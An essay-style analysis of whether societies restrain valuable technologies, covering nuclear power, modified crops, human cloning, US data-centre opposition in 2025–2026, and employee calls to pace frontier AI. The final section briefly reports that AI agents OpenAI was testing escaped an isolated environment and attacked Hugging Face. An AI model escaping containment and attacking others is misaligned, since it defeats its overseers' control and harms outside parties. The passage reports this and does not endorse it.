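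Even employers sometimes wanted a slower pace. In 1829 a committee in the East Midlands lace trade tried to get the owners of about 4,000 machines to sign an agreement limiting them to 12 hours a day instead of 18 or 20. Nearly half the machines belonged to people who owned three or fewer, so the plan needed hundreds of signatures, and each owner could gain by running machines longer than the others did. A law could have solved that problem within Britain, but it would not have bound competitors in Calais.

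The reform of 1832 came partly in response to the Swing riots, according to research that Caprettini and Voth cite. But it gave the vote mainly to men with some property, so it doesn't show what labourers would have chosen. Parliament, elected under this wider franchise, lifted restrictions on machine exports in 1843.

### Growth of one or two per cent

Britain's economic growth took generations to rise to only one or two per cent a year. An economy growing at 1.5% a year takes 70 years to become about 2.8 times as large, while one growing at 30% takes four. The slower pace gave British society time to adjust between shocks. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and the great riots against it came 44 years later. By then many labourers had seen the machines for decades, and some could leave for the growing towns.

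A four-year transition would leave little time for a new generation to train for different work, or for Parliament to learn from one crisis before the next. If wages or public payments lagged behind output for the same share of the transition as in Britain, workers would wait a few years for the gains instead of most of a lifetime. But British wages eventually rose because employers still needed workers, which they wouldn't under full automation.

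## Nuclear power, modified crops and human cloning

Britain allowed mechanization, but later societies have held back technologies that could have made them better off. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group looks for situations in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would fall mainly on others.

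Shulman thinks cases like nuclear power, genetically modified crops and human cloning are a poor guide to AI, because countries that refused nuclear power or modified crops gave up fairly little and didn't risk defeat by a rival.

### Why the United States stopped building reactors

American companies once built nuclear plants quickly and cheaply. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, plants begun in the late 1960s cost at most $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much.

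These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects to relying on them. If a company borrows at 8% and spreads its spending evenly over the construction period, interest adds about 18% to the cost of a plant that takes four years to build and 84% to the cost of one that takes fourteen. With that increase in construction time, a ninefold rise in overnight cost becomes a fourteenfold rise in the full cost.

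The United States almost stopped building nuclear reactors. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations* (2023), a case study of nuclear power by Jeffrey Heninger, finds that the country has completed only two reactors begun since 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Older reactors still supply about a fifth of US electricity.

Heninger traces the rise in cost to regulation. Local protesters got a plant near San Francisco cancelled in the early 1960s. The movement spread but never won a national ban, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made its safety rules steadily stricter, sometimes while plants were under construction. Heninger isn't sure whether activists intended to make reactors too expensive or the regulator had no reason to care whether anyone built them.

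But regulation explains only part of the rise. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the costs of one standard plant design. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. The cost of the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety inspections and similar interruptions on site caused roughly 30% of that rise, and design changes, made partly for safety, caused another 30%. Most of the rest came from falling productivity in construction, for example because crews lacked tools and materials.

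The containment building accounts for only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant. But they suggest that reactors would have become more expensive even if nobody had opposed them.

Other countries may have controlled costs better. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* compares 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that US costs rose unusually fast, while South Korea's fell continuously. A single Korean company designs, builds and runs the country's reactors. If the Korean figures are right, high costs result from how a country builds and regulates reactors, not from the technology. But Koomey and colleagues accuse the study of choosing data selectively, and Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently checked South Korean cost figures are largely missing.

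Restraint can also reinforce itself, because companies that build few plants don't learn to build them cheaply. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests this happened to nuclear power. The US record doesn't fit well, because lack of practice can't explain costs that rose while companies were getting plenty of it. Eash-Gates and colleagues find that the cost of a new plant rose by a factor of about 2.15 with every doubling of total US capacity, so three doublings made a plant about ten times as expensive.

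### What the missing reactors would have been worth

Heninger estimates what the United States gave up by assuming that, under better rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. If reactors replaced coal for a fifth of US supply, the country would save

800 million megawatt-hours × $20 = $16 billion a year.

It would also avoid about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution and about $30 billion of climate damage. At the usual $10 million a life, avoiding those deaths is worth another $200 billion. The total is almost $250 billion a year, or less than 1% of US output.

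If the reactors replaced gas, they would save about 2,000 lives and prevent $20 billion of climate damage, together worth about $40 billion, but they would save little or no money. Gas has taken over much of coal's share since 2010, so this lower figure is probably closer to the present loss.

The companies that had to decide whether to build reactors would have received hardly any of the gain from replacing coal. Four-fifths of that gain is the value of longer lives, and people who breathe cleaner air don't pay the reactor's owner for it. A country can therefore lose a lot by refusing a technology even when no company has much reason to fight for it.

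### Closing reactors that already worked

Germany's nuclear shutdown is much better evidence of what public opposition can do, because high construction costs can't explain why a country would close reactors it has already built. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) put the running cost of a German reactor at about $10 per megawatt-hour, less than that of fossil fuel plants.

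Germans had protested against nuclear sites since the 1970s, and in 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached much of the country. A coalition that included the Green Party took office in 1998 and negotiated a plan to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later postponed the closures. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 people demonstrated, and by May her government had restored the 2022 deadline. It closed eight of the seventeen reactors immediately. The last three shut in April 2023.

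Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. Jarvis and colleagues (2022) estimate the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €35 to €95 per resident, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2020 draft had put the annual cost at $12 billion.

A lower risk of accidents doesn't seem to make up for this. If a severe accident would cost €500 billion, closing the ten reactors that Germany shut by 2017 would have to prevent one about every 170 years to be worth even €3 billion a year. Roughly 400 reactors have run worldwide for about forty years, and there have been two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 800 years.

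Yet 81% of German residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and colleagues suspect that people overestimate the danger of reactors and notice air pollution less. That is probably part of the explanation, but some people also dread one large disaster more than the same number of deaths scattered over many years. These people could still want the reactors closed even if they knew all the figures.

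Other countries made similar choices. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its four plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. Japan switched off all its reactors after Fukushima and has restarted some since 2014. Jarvis and colleagues cite a study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, which found that the higher electricity prices after the shutdown led people to use less energy, so more of them died in very cold weather.

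France went the other way after the 1973 oil crisis, when its government announced a huge reactor-building programme without public or parliamentary debate. Reactors now supply about 70% of French electricity. France and Germany were rich neighbours with access to the same technology, yet each kept to its own policy for decades, and Germany never had a military reason to copy France's reactors.

### When gas ran short

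Many governments are now changing their minds about nuclear power. Mondaq's *Rethinking Nuclear* reports that 38 countries have pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Belgium has repealed its phase-out law, Italy is ending its moratorium, and Denmark and Ireland are reconsidering their bans. Governments want power for data centres, and they want secure supplies after Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022 and the Hormuz crisis disrupted energy trade in 2026.

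Taiwan, which keeps barely two weeks' supply of liquefied gas, closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, 74% of voters supported a restart, but the proposal failed because fewer than 25% of eligible voters voted yes. In November 2026, a proposal to return to nuclear power won a smaller majority, 62%, but passed because turnout was higher. The partisan site Freedom Bunker reported these results in *Spain Elects Pro-Reactor Government As Taiwan Ditches ‘Nuclear-Free Homeland’* (2026), citing the Taipei Times.

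In the United States, owners are reopening three closed nuclear plants, according to *ABD kapatılan 3 nükleer santralini yeniden açıyor*, a Turkish news report from Yeniçağ. One, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, will restart under a 20-year agreement with Microsoft. Opposition remains, however, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities may refuse new plants if the communities bear the risks but receive few of the benefits.

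A shutdown can also outlast the opinions that led to it. Germany's government has expressed regret about its nuclear policy. But 24 Канал's *Геть з газової голки*, a Ukrainian article based on Financial Times reporting, says Chancellor Friedrich Merz doesn't plan to restart the old plants and is investing in new kinds of reactor instead.

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear power was easy to restrain because it had substitutes. The reversals fit this view, since governments changed course when gas became scarce and expensive. But Italy has gone without nuclear power for more than thirty years. An economy growing at 30% a year would become 2,600 times as large in thirty years, so a delay that looks temporary in the history of energy could last through an entire AI-driven boom.

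### Crops that Europe buys but seldom grows

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists have altered or inserted, often to make the plants resist insects or weedkillers. In the European Union, a developer needs official approval before anyone may plant or sell such a crop. The EU's food safety authority assesses the risks and member governments vote on approval, but a member state can still ban planting on its own territory. As a result, European farmers grow hardly any genetically modified crops.

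Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina grow modified soya and maize on a huge scale, and European livestock eat a lot of the soya. European consumers therefore get some of the benefit of a technology that their governments mostly keep out of European fields.

Europe's loss from refusing modified crops can't be very large compared with its economy. Farming makes up less than 2% of output in most rich countries. If modified seeds raised the value of everything farms produced by a fifth, a generous assumption, output would rise by less than 0.4%, and only once. In a poor country where farming makes up a quarter of output, the same improvement would raise output by 5%.

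Newer gene-editing techniques can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that crops made this way fall under the rules for genetically modified organisms. In late 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and member governments agreed to treat plants with small edits much like conventional ones.

### Why nobody has cloned a person

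To clone a person, scientists would put the nucleus of one of that person's cells into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, grow an embryo and implant it in a woman. Many countries forbid this. Britain bans implanting a cloned embryo but licenses some research on cloned embryos, while Germany bans both. The United States has no federal law against cloning a person, though some states ban it. A 2005 United Nations declaration opposes human cloning but is not legally binding.

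*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes genetic engineering of humans, including cloning, as a notable case of restraint. Katja Grace, founder of AI Impacts, argues that such engineering could make countries more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it. Strong disapproval seems to be enough to deter countries, even without an explicit agreement. A Chinese court imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

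Barnett and colleagues call cloning a "genuine counterexample" to their thesis, but they discount it because the advantage would come slowly. If a government cloned its thousand best scientists today, the clones would be no more useful than other children for about 25 years, and they might not want to be scientists. Explosive growth would have made the economy hundreds of times larger by then.

Governments lost almost nothing by banning human cloning, because people who want children have other ways to have them, and cloned animals often die young or are born with defects. The bans show that countries can restrain a technology without a treaty if few people want it and many find it repugnant, but not whether people would keep their moral objections if offered a much higher income.

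In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) uses human cloning as a precedent for permanent limits on the computing power that goes into AI systems. He adds that people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from less powerful AI. This claim matters more than the precedent, because a country with a good substitute gives up much less by accepting limits.

### How AI-driven growth compares

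The table adds nuclear weapons, a technology that the great powers did not forgo.

| Technology | Size of the gain | Close substitutes | Could one haven capture the benefit? | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Under 1% of US output a year, mostly better health | Coal, gas, hydroelectric power and now wind and solar | Only its own share, since electricity is hard to send far | Low, though the technology can help a country make weapons |
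| Modified crops | Under 0.4% of output in rich countries, more in poor ones | Conventional seed and imported food | Partly, through exports | Almost none |
| Human cloning | Close to zero for decades | Ordinary births and fertility treatment | There is little to capture | Almost none for decades |
| Nuclear weapons | Little direct economic gain | Only the protection of a nuclear-armed ally | Yes, as power over other states | Very high |
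| AI-driven growth | Output nearly 14 times as large after ten years | Less powerful AI, if it is good enough | Yes, if the haven can get chips | Very high |

Every entry for AI-driven growth is an assumption. The gain follows from the definition of explosive growth and would be much smaller if economists' forecasts are right. The entries for the haven and military value come from Shulman's description of an automated economy, and no such economy has ever existed. The entry on substitutes depends on whether Aguirre is right about less powerful AI. The figures for crops and cloning are also rough guesses, but even large errors would leave both gains far below the one assumed for AI.

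Shulman's point about size is convincing. In its first year, 30% growth would give the US extra output worth more than thirty times the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power, and the gap would widen every year. Politicians might therefore not ignore a gain of several trillion dollars, even though they ignored a saving of $16 billion.

His argument about havens is weaker. Even if a few havens could get the full benefit of AI, other countries wouldn't necessarily give up their restrictions. Brazil's soya exports make Europe's restrictions on modified crops cheaper to keep, because European farmers can buy the soya without growing it. A country could likewise ban automated factories at home and import what they make elsewhere, provided it had something to sell in return. It would still have to worry about the haven's army, so his argument depends mainly on military rivalry.

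Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the major powers all either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them, because nothing else gave them similar power. Most countries nevertheless have no nuclear weapons, and Grace considers the limits on their spread an impressive feat of coordination. If AI follows this pattern, many smaller countries might hold back under an ally's protection while the major powers go ahead. That would hardly slow world growth, because the major powers make up so much of the world economy.

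None of these cases offered a large and quick rise in income, so they can't show whether restraint would survive the pressures Shulman expects from AI. Shulman says that higher stakes could also increase the demand for regulation. People might accept far stricter rules for a technology that could overturn the balance of power than they did for nuclear plants.

### Bigger gains that nobody took

Some unused technologies seem to be worth much more than nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The upper figure is close to a tenth of today's world output. Geoengineering would cost perhaps a thousandth of what its benefits are worth, yet scientists and environmental groups have prevented even small experiments.

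The same table puts the loss from avoiding human challenge trials during the Covid-19 pandemic at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. No company ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in ordinary trials.

Grace adds cases from medicine. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes about 500,000 deaths a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Nobody was trying to stop penicillin's development. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

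Her examples show that a large benefit to society doesn't guarantee quick adoption. But penicillin and the vaccines were eventually adopted, after delays of years or decades. Her list is also a set of guesses about which technologies have substantial economic value, and AI Impacts says it hasn't investigated modified crops or the genetic engineering of humans.

AI Impacts gives the strongest reason to doubt that these cases apply to AI. It argues that the people who could have used the technology would have received little of its value. A Covid vaccine that arrived a month earlier might have saved thousands of lives without earning its maker much more money. If the maker had broken the rules and infected volunteers to test the vaccine, it could have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps its business. AI companies, by contrast, can sell what they make, and Microsoft invested $10 billion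 in OpenAI because it expected to profit.

Fast development also makes AI harder to hold back. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a LessWrong post that discusses the nuclear case, argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and recover its costs a few years later. If a reactor takes fourteen years to build, regulators have all that time to change the rules before it earns anything.

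Regulators' incentives might instead favor blocking AI. AI Impacts points out that people blame a regulator who approves something harmful but rarely one who blocks something useful. If governments passed a law requiring firms to get approval before using AI in medicine or transport, officials might refuse many uses that would do more good than harm. This could keep growth below 30% for a long time, even if nobody had voted against growth.

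Limits on AI would be harder to enforce than limits on reactors in one respect, because a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre that trains a dangerous AI system may look just like one that updates a search engine. AI Impacts worries that rules as effective as those for nuclear power wouldn't be enough, since a single powerful system could threaten the whole world. A government that only wanted slower growth could tolerate more failures, because one illegal system wouldn't make the world economy grow by 30%.

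## Local opposition to data centres in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, hundreds of American communities tried to keep out data centres, the warehouses of computers where AI systems are trained and run. Neighbours can't tell what the computers are working on, but they can see the building, hear its cooling fans and read their electricity bills. Communities seldom needed a law about AI to oppose a data centre, because a developer already needs permission from several authorities to build one.

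### Why a town can refuse

A town or county decides what owners may build on their land. A utility or grid operator has to agree to connect the data centre. State regulators issue permits for the exhaust from its generators and for the rainwater that runs off the construction site. Any of these authorities can delay a project, and some can stop it. The noise, smoke and demand for water affect the area around the data centre, even though the people who use its computers may live anywhere.

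Philadelphia Magazine's *Suburban Philadelphians Are Fighting Against Data Centers. Can They Win?* (2026) describes a typical fight in Upper Merion, Pennsylvania, where a developer proposed a campus of 4.6 million square feet. Residents argued that it would bring constant high-pitched whirring and black smog from the generators, and the township's supervisors unanimously rejected it in August 2026. Data centres' water use causes similar anger. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) mentions a project that used 29 million gallons in fifteen months before nearby residents noticed low water pressure.

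People who live far from a data centre also object to it, because it can raise their electricity bills. If a utility builds new power lines for a data centre and divides the cost among all its customers, households miles away pay part of it. One resident quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that the cost "doesn't go to the developer." Data centres now use just under 6% of American electricity, and the research firm BloombergNEF expects that share to reach about 20% by 2035, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

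### The Texas pause

Texas has more planned data centres than any other state, and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, once wanted the state to be the centre of AI development. On August 3, 2026, he ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited every project in the queue. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres.

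The order applied to data centres of every size and purpose, including cryptocurrency mines. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), it probably excluded about 50 counties that the main Texas grid doesn't serve, such as El Paso, and sites that generated all their own power. Owners had to disclose their tax breaks, power and water use, plans to limit noise and traffic, and who controlled the project.

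More data centre developers in Texas answered the state's questions when they risked losing a grid connection. Only 28 of 377 firms had replied to an earlier state survey, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. By early December, 95% of the projects in the audit had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). (ERCOT is the state's grid operator.) But only six of more than 400 projects were willing to let the state publish their individual answers.

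In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, which also affected many of the self-powered sites. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites two campaign groups who found that the regulator still mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres within days of the order. Abbott's press secretary denied that the regulator had approved any permits.

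On November 3 Abbott lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer pause. About two weeks later the regulator resumed normal permitting. The pause had lasted only eight weeks, and ERCOT had not yet published its findings. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the first permit apparently went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The hold on grid connections continued, and ERCOT's report is due on December 10. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and wants to stop approvals again until the legislature passes stricter laws, but she will need Republican votes to pass them.

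### Refusals that ended differently

In February 2026, the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, rejected a proposed 27,000-square-foot data centre, small by the industry's standards, less than two weeks after residents learned of it. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 300 people came to a meeting room meant for 80, and that the council voted unanimously to restore the original plan for a park on the site.

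Loudoun County in Virginia had much more reason to accept new data centres. It already has about 233 data centre buildings, which paid $1.2 billion in property tax in the 2026 fiscal year, or 39% of the county's budget. Amazon bought a former university campus there for $427 million and planned four more buildings. In October it dropped the plan, promised never to build data centres on the land, and agreed to donate 25 acres and $5 million to the county, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post.

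If the four buildings had paid the average tax, they would have brought in about $21 million a year, less than 1% of the county's budget. A poor county with no data centres might have valued the same sum much more. In Jones's models, too, people who are already rich accept less danger for extra income.

Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but Fortune (2026) reports that construction began a few weeks later.

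Singapore's government paused new data centres nationwide in 2019 and began approving them again in 2022, in small numbers and under stricter efficiency rules. Meanwhile, developers built heavily in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia.

### How much opponents have stopped

The best-known count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) includes projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, the data service of an energy news site, counts only cancellations. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) gives Heatmap Pro's figure for 2025, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives Heatmap Pro's newer figures. A third count, by Relae, appears in McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*.

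| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | at least 25 | – |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | – | about $130 billion |
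| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

These rows can't be added up, because the same project may be counted as delayed in the winter and as cancelled by its developer in the summer. Heatmap Pro's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's. The average project in Relae's count was worth $4 billion, so a few large projects that appear on only one list could explain most of the gap.

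Heatmap Pro estimates that cancellations in the first nine months of 2026 totalled at least $260 billion, and considers this too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But developers announce far more than they build. Texas now requires applicants for grid connections to disclose whether they have requested the same power elsewhere in the state, because one data centre can appear in the queue several times. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that companies will build only 121 of the 300 GW they have announced for 2027 to 2030. At that rate, about $105 billion of the $260 billion in cancelled plans would otherwise have been built.

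American data centre capacity under construction rose by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield in The National's *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Data Center Watch counted 120 blocked or delayed projects in almost the same period.

### What people object to

Heatmap Pro and the pollster Embold Research found in August 2026 that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier, they were roughly evenly split. Most Americans don't live beside a data centre, so few can have changed their minds because of noise they heard themselves. Many probably had no settled view in 2025, and a view that formed within a year could change again.

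Some opponents object to more than the location. *Data Centers Are Controversial, But It's Not Stopping Construction* (Goreham, 2026) cites a poll by the Economist and YouGov in which 61% of adults opposed a new data centre in their community and 51% thought data centres were bad for the country. At least 10% of adults therefore oppose having one nearby without thinking that data centres harm the country, but the 51% are too many to dismiss the whole movement as a wish to put the buildings somewhere else.

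The complaints are mostly about water and prices. The Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) quotes Clayton Tucker, Texas's newly elected agriculture commissioner, who heard from ranchers across the state that data centres threatened their water. Electricity prices became part of the wider campaign argument about the cost of living. The same complaints would apply to a large aluminium smelter. In New Brunswick, though, the activist who announced the council's decision cursed "Big Tech" and called for communities instead of data centres. A building that small can't have threatened much water or power, so distrust of the companies, or the loss of a park, must have mattered more there.

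Outside money may well help some of the 833 opposition groups that Data Center Watch had found by March, but it wouldn't explain why three-quarters of a national sample share their view. Industry supporters suspect that outsiders are behind the protests. Energy commentators have accused national environmental funders of paying for groups that look local, and one developer in Utah claimed that his opponents had arrived by bus.

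Voters seem willing to block data centres when asked directly, but it is less clear whether they care enough to choose candidates on that basis. In November 2026, voters in 38 places considered at least 41 local measures on data centres and approved nearly every moratorium. Yet Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) argues that the issue probably didn't change many votes for candidates, even though it featured heavily in their advertisements.

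Many politicians have concluded that opposition comes from the terms on which data centres are built. Rystad Energy finds that most of the winning Democratic candidates for governor campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs rather than on stopping them. In July a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill with the same aim. If they are right, better terms should reduce opposition, and developers have started to test this.

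### Paying, moving and suing

President Trump has urged developers to pay residents near a site a "dividend". Utilities are also changing their terms. From January 2027, Virginia will require large new electricity users to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or up to $750 million for a 500-megawatt campus. Some operators in Texas accepted Governor Abbott's conditions within a week of his August order (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*).

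The gains that developers now offer can look small to a town's residents. Abilene, Texas, has a huge campus for OpenAI's Stargate project, and Oracle says the city will collect about $30 million a year even after a tax discount. That is about $230 for each of its roughly 130,000 residents. Estimates of the permanent jobs range from about 100 to 1,000. Kern reports that rents there have risen by nearly 50%, so a tenant who used to pay $1,000 a month might now pay almost $6,000 more a year, though the project may not have caused the whole increase. The city's sales tax revenue has risen by a third, so shopkeepers and landlords probably benefit more than tenants do.

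Developers can avoid the argument about bills by generating electricity on site. S&P Global reports that about 55 GW of on-site generating capacity was in the first stages of construction in North America. These plants usually burn gas, however, so residents complain about smoke instead. They also need air permits, which gives states another way to stop them. About half of the data centre capacity planned in Texas will generate at least some of its own power, and Rystad Energy expects a new permit pause to affect most of those projects again.

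Some developers and city officials have gone to court to overcome local opposition. After Upper Merion rejected his proposed campus, the developer Brian O'Neill sued the township to force its approval, while pursuing another site at a former steel mill a few miles away. In Edgerton, Kansas, city officials sued residents so that a project could go ahead. State governments could override local refusals, but they have lately moved towards restricting data centres. In July, New York paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whom Data Center Watch followed in November, 12 supported bans or moratoria.

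### Less building or building elsewhere

Goreham, who favours data centres, argues that bans just move construction to places that want the tax revenue. So far the evidence mostly supports him. More than 300 US cities, towns and counties have imposed bans or moratoria, out of about 39,000. But many of the 39,000 have no suitable site, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some places now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one.

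Shortages of power and equipment also weaken the effect of a local refusal. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be late, partly because power and grid equipment were scarce. If a town turns away a developer that is short of transformers, the developer can install the ones it has in another town, and total building hardly falls. A refusal reduces total building only when approved sites are the scarcest thing a developer needs.

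Statewide pauses are harder to get around, but even they may cause little delay. Rystad Energy estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW of capacity. If it lasted another year, the US would have 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a delay of three to four months at the pace of building Rystad Energy expects by then. Slow construction delays much more, pushing back over 20 GW, or nearly a third of the capacity expected in 2027 and 2028.

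Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, see little danger for 2027, because builders have already begun about three-quarters of the capacity due in the largest states. They are more worried about 2028, when they expect 62 GW of new American capacity, most of it not yet started. They call a long freeze on data centres in Texas the biggest single risk to that capacity. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, finds that nine states, which together have 159 GW of planned capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause.

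Local opposition has therefore probably moved and delayed data centre construction, and made it more expensive, without yet reducing the total by much. This may be partly because of timing. Most data centres built in early 2026 got their permits before public opinion turned, and refusals from 2026 would show up in the figures for 2028.

### If the building had to keep doubling

Explosive growth would need far more sites. If American data centres started at 177 GW and grew by 30% a year for ten years, they would need about 2,400 GW, roughly five times the country's average electricity use today. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, perhaps by a lot. But every few years developers would still have to find as many new sites as they had used in total until then, and they would use the easiest sites first.

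Developers would also have more to offer. A developer who set aside 2% of the cost of a $16 billion data centre could pay $32,000 to every resident of a town of 10,000 people. Nobody seems to have asked residents whether they would accept such an offer. Those who object to the noise or the bills might accept, but those who reject AI on principle presumably wouldn't.

Without such payments, a town has little reason to host a data centre, because it gets the benefits of AI wherever the computers are. Suppose there are 100 towns, and each data centre brings every town a benefit of 1 but imposes a loss of 20 on its host. If every town hosts one, each gains 100 and loses 20, for a net gain of 80. Yet each town would do better by refusing, because it would avoid the loss of 20 and give up a benefit of only 1. If they all refuse, they all get nothing. Towns acting separately could therefore refuse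 growth that would leave them all better off, whereas in the earlier example of a town offered $50,000 raises, people acting separately could accept growth that left them all worse off.

A developer who earns 30 from each data centre can afford to pay each host more than 19, which is enough to gain its consent. The local veto would then make growth more expensive without preventing it, and residents near the sites would share the gains. It would be harder to use payments to win over a governor who blocks data centres across a whole state, because she answers to millions of voters, most of whom would live too far from any site to be paid.

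Residents might keep this bargaining power longer than workers would. Threatening to strike gives the dockworkers little leverage once a terminal can run without them, but a fully automated economy would still need land. However, residents' refusal only holds if courts and governments enforce it, and in Saline it lasted a few weeks.

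## Calls to slow frontier AI in 2026

While towns were turning away data centres, some of the people who build AI were asking for a way to slow frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, which a handful of companies develop. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and its rivals have since disclosed other break-ins by AI systems.

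### A request for a brake

On July 28, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warned that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They added that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

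The list grew from 1,171 names to at least 1,324, a figure from the programmer Simon Willison. It included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

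The employees asked for tools to slow AI down but didn't say when anyone should use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Someone who thought a slowdown would be a mistake in 2026 could still sign, so the number of employees who wanted one was probably smaller than the number who signed.

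The calls are better evidence that people inside the companies felt unable to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In the earlier game between two states, a state that fears the race will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. A public list of names could help build that confidence between companies.

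### Amodei's three steps

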